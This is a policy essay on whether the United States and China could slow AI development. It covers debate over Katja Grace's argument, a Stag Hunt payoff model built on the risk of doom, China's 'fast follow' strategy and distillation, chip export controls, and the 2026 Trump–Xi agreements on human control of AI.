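Grace argued that people who haven't thought hard about a question should prefer actions that are good on almost any view of the world. Slowing a dangerous technology seemed to her like one of these. She thought encouraging an arms race between superpowers was good only if a particular, complicated theory was correct, and terrible otherwise.

A LessWrong commenter called ThomasW replied that many people around the US government would think it obviously good to be ahead of China in every technology, and would see the claim that AI might destroy humanity as the complicated theory. He thought Grace's argument was suspect because an official who took her advice to stick to the obvious might try to speed AI up.

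Another reader answered that every government would like more power, but people in other countries wouldn't agree that this was good, so it wasn't something almost everyone would consider good. The reader added that Grace was writing for people already worried about AI, not for the US Secretary of State. ThomasW spelled out the objection in a second comment, but later withdrew the comment because it claimed too much. It implied that a way of reasoning is suspect if people with false beliefs could use it to reach bad conclusions, which would make every way of reasoning suspect. He kept the narrower point that the argument would persuade mainly people who already thought slowing AI was good. The other reader largely accepted this but thought that people sometimes need help to see what follows from their own beliefs.

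The narrower point is a fair prediction about Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how key members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out. The ideas that spread through policy circles were that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. Combined with rivalry with China, they led to a strategy of restricting China's access to chips to hold it back. These ideas make AI sound hugely important without implying that its builder might lose control of it, so officials could take the technology very seriously and still conclude that they should build it first.

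Some readers thought that Grace had ignored national security. One said that for people in certain jobs, proposing to suppress AI research was close to advocating treason, and that merely associating with people who proposed it could lose them promotions. Another preferred to accelerate safety research, because trying to slow AI would make an enemy of a powerful industry with military connections. A sceptical commenter asked what this enemy was supposed to do, and whether protesters outside DeepMind's headquarters should expect intelligence agencies to have them arrested. The commenters who raised these concerns offered no evidence of retaliation. They didn't need any for their more ordinary point that officials who think of AI as a source of military power will judge a slowdown by its effect on that power.

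### Is there a finish line?

Grace's defenders have questioned whether being first matters as much as those officials think. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told Vox that the usual story of a US–China arms race is flawed. According to CSET's summary, she argued that a race implies that whoever reaches the finish line first wins, but AI has no finish line.

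ChinaTalk's *AI Race* accepts that there is no clear endpoint but draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States must at least stay ahead of China because even a brief lead could have long-term consequences. It calls a marathon a definite race, because nobody can undo the result once someone has won, and AI an indefinite one. But if the race never ends, a country that falls behind has further chances to catch up. The argument for urgency therefore depends on whether a country can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

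Alexander's comparison of AI with cars and computers is a problem for people who say both that AI is just another technology, so safety can wait, and that falling behind would be disastrous. Latecomers can copy an ordinary technology. But if AI could improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming, the leader would have no chance to find and fix the AI's faults at one level of ability before it reached the next. Alexander said that everyone he knew who believed in such a rapid takeoff was also very pessimistic about surviving it. In 2023 he doubted it would happen, because the supply of computing power seemed to limit progress.

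The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, such as one where AI could give its owner a large military advantage for ten or twenty years without ever escaping control. A commenter on Alexander's essay argued that this had happened with cars. The commenter said that the United States dominated car-making from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars, and that the Germans had more horses than trucks in the second. Germany would eventually have as many cars as anyone, but too late to help it in the war.

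Other readers answered that Germany had less industry and very little oil, so it would have been short of trucks even if its engineers had stayed ahead. Similarly, a country with more chips, electricity and skilled people may recover more easily from a late start in AI. Alexander allows that AI might decide the outcome of a badly timed war. A short slowdown looks fairly safe if war is unlikely and the slower country has the resources to catch up, and much riskier if either condition fails.

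The commenter also argued that a large lead gives a country room to slow down and make its technology safe, as he thought the United States had done with nuclear power. That is a reason to value a lead, but the lead makes AI safer only if the country uses it to slow down and work on safety instead of using every gain to get further ahead.

### Could an agreement hold?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be too easy to break. He thought that by the time the American and Chinese governments took superintelligence seriously enough to worry about safety, they would also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and race ahead, and would fear that the other was about to. He pointed to the poor record of treaties on climate change, which he considered a much easier problem.

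Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far as possible from the AI safety camp, made a related argument on social media in 2026. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation deters an attack. Ash argued that AGI is different on the safety camp's own view, because "[m]aking it and 'firing' it are the same action." If a country held back and its rival secretly built an AI that obeyed it, the first country would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless P(doom) is "well north of 50%".

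*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, replies to both. It points out that building nuclear weapons may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but using them against an enemy that can strike back is closer to a Stag Hunt. In the post's example, a country that attacks a peaceful rival loses two units to retaliation, so it is better off holding back. If the rival is going to attack anyway, striking destroys some of its weapons and reduces the loss from five units to four. AI can have the same structure without any retaliation, because the builder's own machine may destroy it.

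The model works as follows. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the size of the harm if it doesn't, and *p* the probability of doom. Losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. If both countries build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first superintelligence settles the outcome for both. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
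|---|---|---|
| **Country builds** | −*pD* | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| **Country refrains** | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | 0 |

If the rival refrains, building is worse than refraining when *pD* exceeds (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the game is a Stag Hunt and neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. The threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula also reproduces the lower threshold in Grace's game. A lone builder there gains nine if the world survives and loses eleven if it doesn't, so the threshold is 9/(9 + 11), or 45%.

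The post calls it conservative to treat doom as nine times as bad as winning is good. It notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say it isn't zero. But at that ratio, a 10% risk is only just enough to make racing not worthwhile, and the people who run AI companies may value winning unusually highly. If someone values winning twice as much as they fear doom, the threshold rises to 67%. One commenter suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that most government decision-makers weren't thinking about life extension, though company heads might be.

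Each country also applies the formula to its own beliefs. If both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%, the optimistic country does better by building whether or not its rival does. The pessimistic country, knowing this, does better by building too, so the pause fails even though one side had good reason to keep it. A country that expects to win is also less interested in an agreement. With the same ratio and an 80% chance of finishing first, it would prefer an open race to a mutual pause if the risk were below about 6%.

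In the 2026 model, matching a committed builder is always the better choice unless doom is certain. Grace's 90% threshold, above which matching is no longer worthwhile, disappears because the model leaves out the cost of building. Its author added in the comments that a similar threshold would appear if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, since a second project would then increase the danger for everyone.

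The author correctly argues that Ash's fear of losing can't turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is. But the fear still affects how much a country has to trust its rival. Suppose the risk of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should build if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to build. If losing is as bad as doom, that figure falls to 20%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory as much as extinction could therefore want a mutual pause and still abandon it on fairly weak evidence of cheating.

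The author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and says that a treaty in a Stag Hunt technically needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest here. If the two governments become convinced of AI's power and its danger at the same time, *W* rises along with *p*, and the threshold may rise too. Success at safety research could also undermine a pause, because a country that secretly learned how to control its AI would face a lower risk from building it. An agreement would have to keep each side confident of the other's compliance through such changes, which is much harder than getting them to sign.

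Some policy analysts still begin with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, Root (2026) starts with a single round of that game between the United States and China. He finds that the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but that each does best by sabotaging the other. Root also describes the risks of AGI as "not-yet-quantified", and in the Stag Hunt model the size of those risks determines whether a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right place to start.

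## Would China race on if the United States slowed?

The race objection assumes that China would keep building powerful AI if the United States held back. Grace first questions who "we" are in the claim that "we" can't slow down because the other side would win. People who say this usually mean the United States or the AI safety community, which Grace finds an odd restriction for anyone worried about the whole world. If Americans have no good option, people elsewhere may have one, and anyone who can talk to them can suggest it.

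The objection assumes that the United States would pass laws against the risks of AI, but can't because China would race ahead. If so, Grace argues, China is "in a great place to mitigate AI risk", because it could propose a mutual slowdown and the United States would accept.

Grace also doubted that people in Asia are beyond persuasion. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers there, and perhaps a hundred had replied. She found dealing with them "a lot like interacting with people in the US". This slight evidence suggests that Chinese researchers are approachable, but not that they share her fears or could persuade their government.

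Grace's stronger point is that people imagine an enemy will believe falsehoods if those beliefs would help it race, and they mistake this for realism. If advanced AI would probably kill whoever built it, Chinese leaders have as much reason as American ones to find that out. Whether China would slow down depends on what its leaders currently think they are building.

### Racing or following

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, described China's strategy as "fast follow". He divided the AI industry into computing power, models and applications. By his account, China expects to need ten years to catch up with American chip production. Until then it will accept somewhat weaker models, using smuggled chips and stolen advances to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. It hopes to win on applications, since a slightly worse model that helps run factories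 and pilot drones may give a country more power than a better one that answers questions in a data centre.

Alexander inferred that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence, because if they did, a gap of a year or two would alarm them. He named one notable exception, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek. His account comes mostly from personal conversations, although he said two other analysts had reached similar conclusions.

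The essayist Gwern Branwen had made a similar argument in 2024, drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions of China. Branwen thought there was no race, because China had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project and was confident it could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough.

Some of China's published policy is consistent with this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI use by people and businesses, including more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and software agents by 2027. But the council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, which goes beyond following other countries.

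The goals and spending of Chinese companies also give reason to doubt that China is content to follow. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That was far less than the hundreds of billions that American companies were spending, but it was a lot for a company that only wanted to apply other people's inventions. Alexander's claim that China isn't interested in competing on models looks even weaker after a year in which Chinese companies released models close to the best American ones.

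The evidence fits the view that China's government mainly wants useful AI, while some Chinese companies want to reach the frontier. If so, an American slowdown probably wouldn't stop those companies, but it might not provoke a national crash programme either. If the government doesn't believe in superintelligence, it has less reason to race for a decisive advantage, which helps Grace's argument. But it also has less reason to fear AI and accept burdensome limits, which weakens her argument.

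### The size of the lead

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best proprietary ones. For each open model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index that tracks progress over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

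The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that customers could use the model from 23 October. Measured to that date, the lag was only about seven weeks.

Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests whose questions they can see. These comparisons leave out unreleased models. As Raschka says, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with such models, so the true American lead could be longer than three months.

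Even so, the measured gap is much smaller than Alexander's figures suggest. In 2025 he estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. Either computing power matters less than he assumed, or Chinese developers have ways to make up for having less.

Alexander used the tenfold advantage to argue that safety rules could hardly make the United States lose the race. The rules then under discussion mainly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, a thousandth or less of the $25–75 billion cost of training OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the total to about 1% of the training cost. If later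 rules on outside audits and chip tracking added another 1%, a company that could have built a model ten times the size of China's best would instead build one about 9.8 times the size.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objected that companies can't neatly separate safety work, because coordinating it slows everyone else down. Alexander replied that his 1% already included this slowdown. But he had asked only a few people, and a delay can matter more than its cost when the lead is three months. In his essay, he considers that the true figure might be 10%, which would still leave the American model about nine times as large.

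This is a good answer to people who say that any safety rule would let China win, but it doesn't defend a long unilateral pause, and Alexander doesn't claim it does. He notes that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and he concedes that fear of China could become a relevant objection if the United States adopted much stricter rules around the time China's chip shortage ended, probably in the 2030s.

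### Chips

Alexander thinks export controls matter far more than safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that ratio to ten, and selling China advanced chips could cut it to about two. He thinks a government should worry more about those sales than about a 1% cost to its own developers.

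Washington has since tightened the controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a rule issued on 16 November that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify who is using their chips. The rule also adds licensing requirements for sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the US government sees a high risk of diversion.

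Enforcement of the export controls has been uneven. Officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held off to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The controls therefore depend partly on how much a president wants a trade deal.

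Chip controls could let the United States slow down for longer before China catches up, because they limit China's computing power. They could also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because China sees them as an attempt to hold it back. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Beijing has criticised the controls for constraining its companies.

### Learning from the leader

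Chinese developers can partly make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's outputs. These outputs can be answers to questions or demonstrations of how to complete tasks. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to further train an Alibaba model. Reuters found that this technique, known as distillation, had since spread from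 academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with official encouragement, as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow China too.

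Sources disagree about how heavily China's progress depends on American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since American officials are building a case about stolen intellectual property and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

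Events in the second half of 2026 offer a rough test. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, 佘 (2026) says that Chinese companies released no flagship models for more than two months after Moonshot's Kimi K3. The lull came after Anthropic tried to strengthen its defences against distillation, and many people took it as proof that Chinese developers had lost their source of progress. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 presents as a direct counterexample. Moonshot had also attributed K3's gains to its own architectural changes.

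K3.1 Pro makes complete dependence unlikely, but a large partial dependence is still possible. Moonshot could have found ways around the improved defences, or used American outputs collected earlier. The lull is also weak evidence, since companies often go a couple of months between major releases.

The answer affects how soon China would catch up. If China is three months behind, the United States slows by a fraction *s*, and a fraction *d* of China's pace depends on America's, then China gains at a rate of *s*(1 − *d*) and catches up after 3/[*s*(1 − *d*)] months.

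| American slowdown | Time to draw level if China's pace is independent | Time if half of it depends on America's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 year |
| Complete stop | 3 months | 6 months |

These figures are illustrative, and a nine-month lead would triple all of them. The last row may also overstate how much China's dependence on American models would protect the US lead. If American companies stopped improving their models but kept selling access to them, Chinese developers could go on learning from those models until they caught up. Having no stronger model to learn from would slow them mainly after that point.

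Mild slowing therefore seems to risk little of the United States' lead under almost any assumption, while a complete halt could erase its measured lead within months. The claim that China mostly copies is also in tension with the race objection, because if it is true, an American slowdown should hold China back too, at least near the frontier.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Grace suggested that China could propose a mutual slowdown, and a summit in Washington in September 2026 partly tested this idea. Xi Jinping said there that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times reported that Trump argued for unfettered development to keep America's edge, and had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

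Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

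The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". Trump said he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it, but had not gone into how to define it.

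Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even if both sides kept the promise, it would govern how armed forces use AI and leave companies free to build more powerful models.

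None of this is an agreement to slow AI. An incident channel might help two racing countries avoid an accidental war, and "human control" is vague enough that a government could endorse it while building AI as fast as it can. Xi has not publicly offered the mutual slowdown that Grace imagined, so nobody knows whether Washington would accept one. But Trump's response to milder proposals casts doubt on her premise that only fear of China is holding back American regulation. He also objects to regulation because he thinks it hampers innovation, and a Chinese offer wouldn't remove that objection.

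American restraint might still make a Chinese offer more likely. Alexander says that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to the United States, and that the cautious side could gain influence if the United States took safety seriously. Limited unilateral steps could plausibly lead to mutual ones in this way, though he doesn't claim that this has happened.

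If the two countries agreed to slow down by limiting the computing power used to train a model, each would have to verify how many advanced chips the other has, where they are, and whether they are training new models or running old ones. The count would have to include chips rented abroad, smuggled chips and those that China makes itself. Tags that report a chip's location and use could help, and Alexander calls them a key technology for monitoring any international pause. But China would have to trust tags on American chips, and the United States would need equivalent checks on Chinese ones. Each side would also want to know about the other's unreleased models, which public rankings don't show, and about better algorithms that let a developer do more with the permitted computing power. Inspectors who could find all this out would come close to the commercial and military secrets that both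 governments most want to protect.
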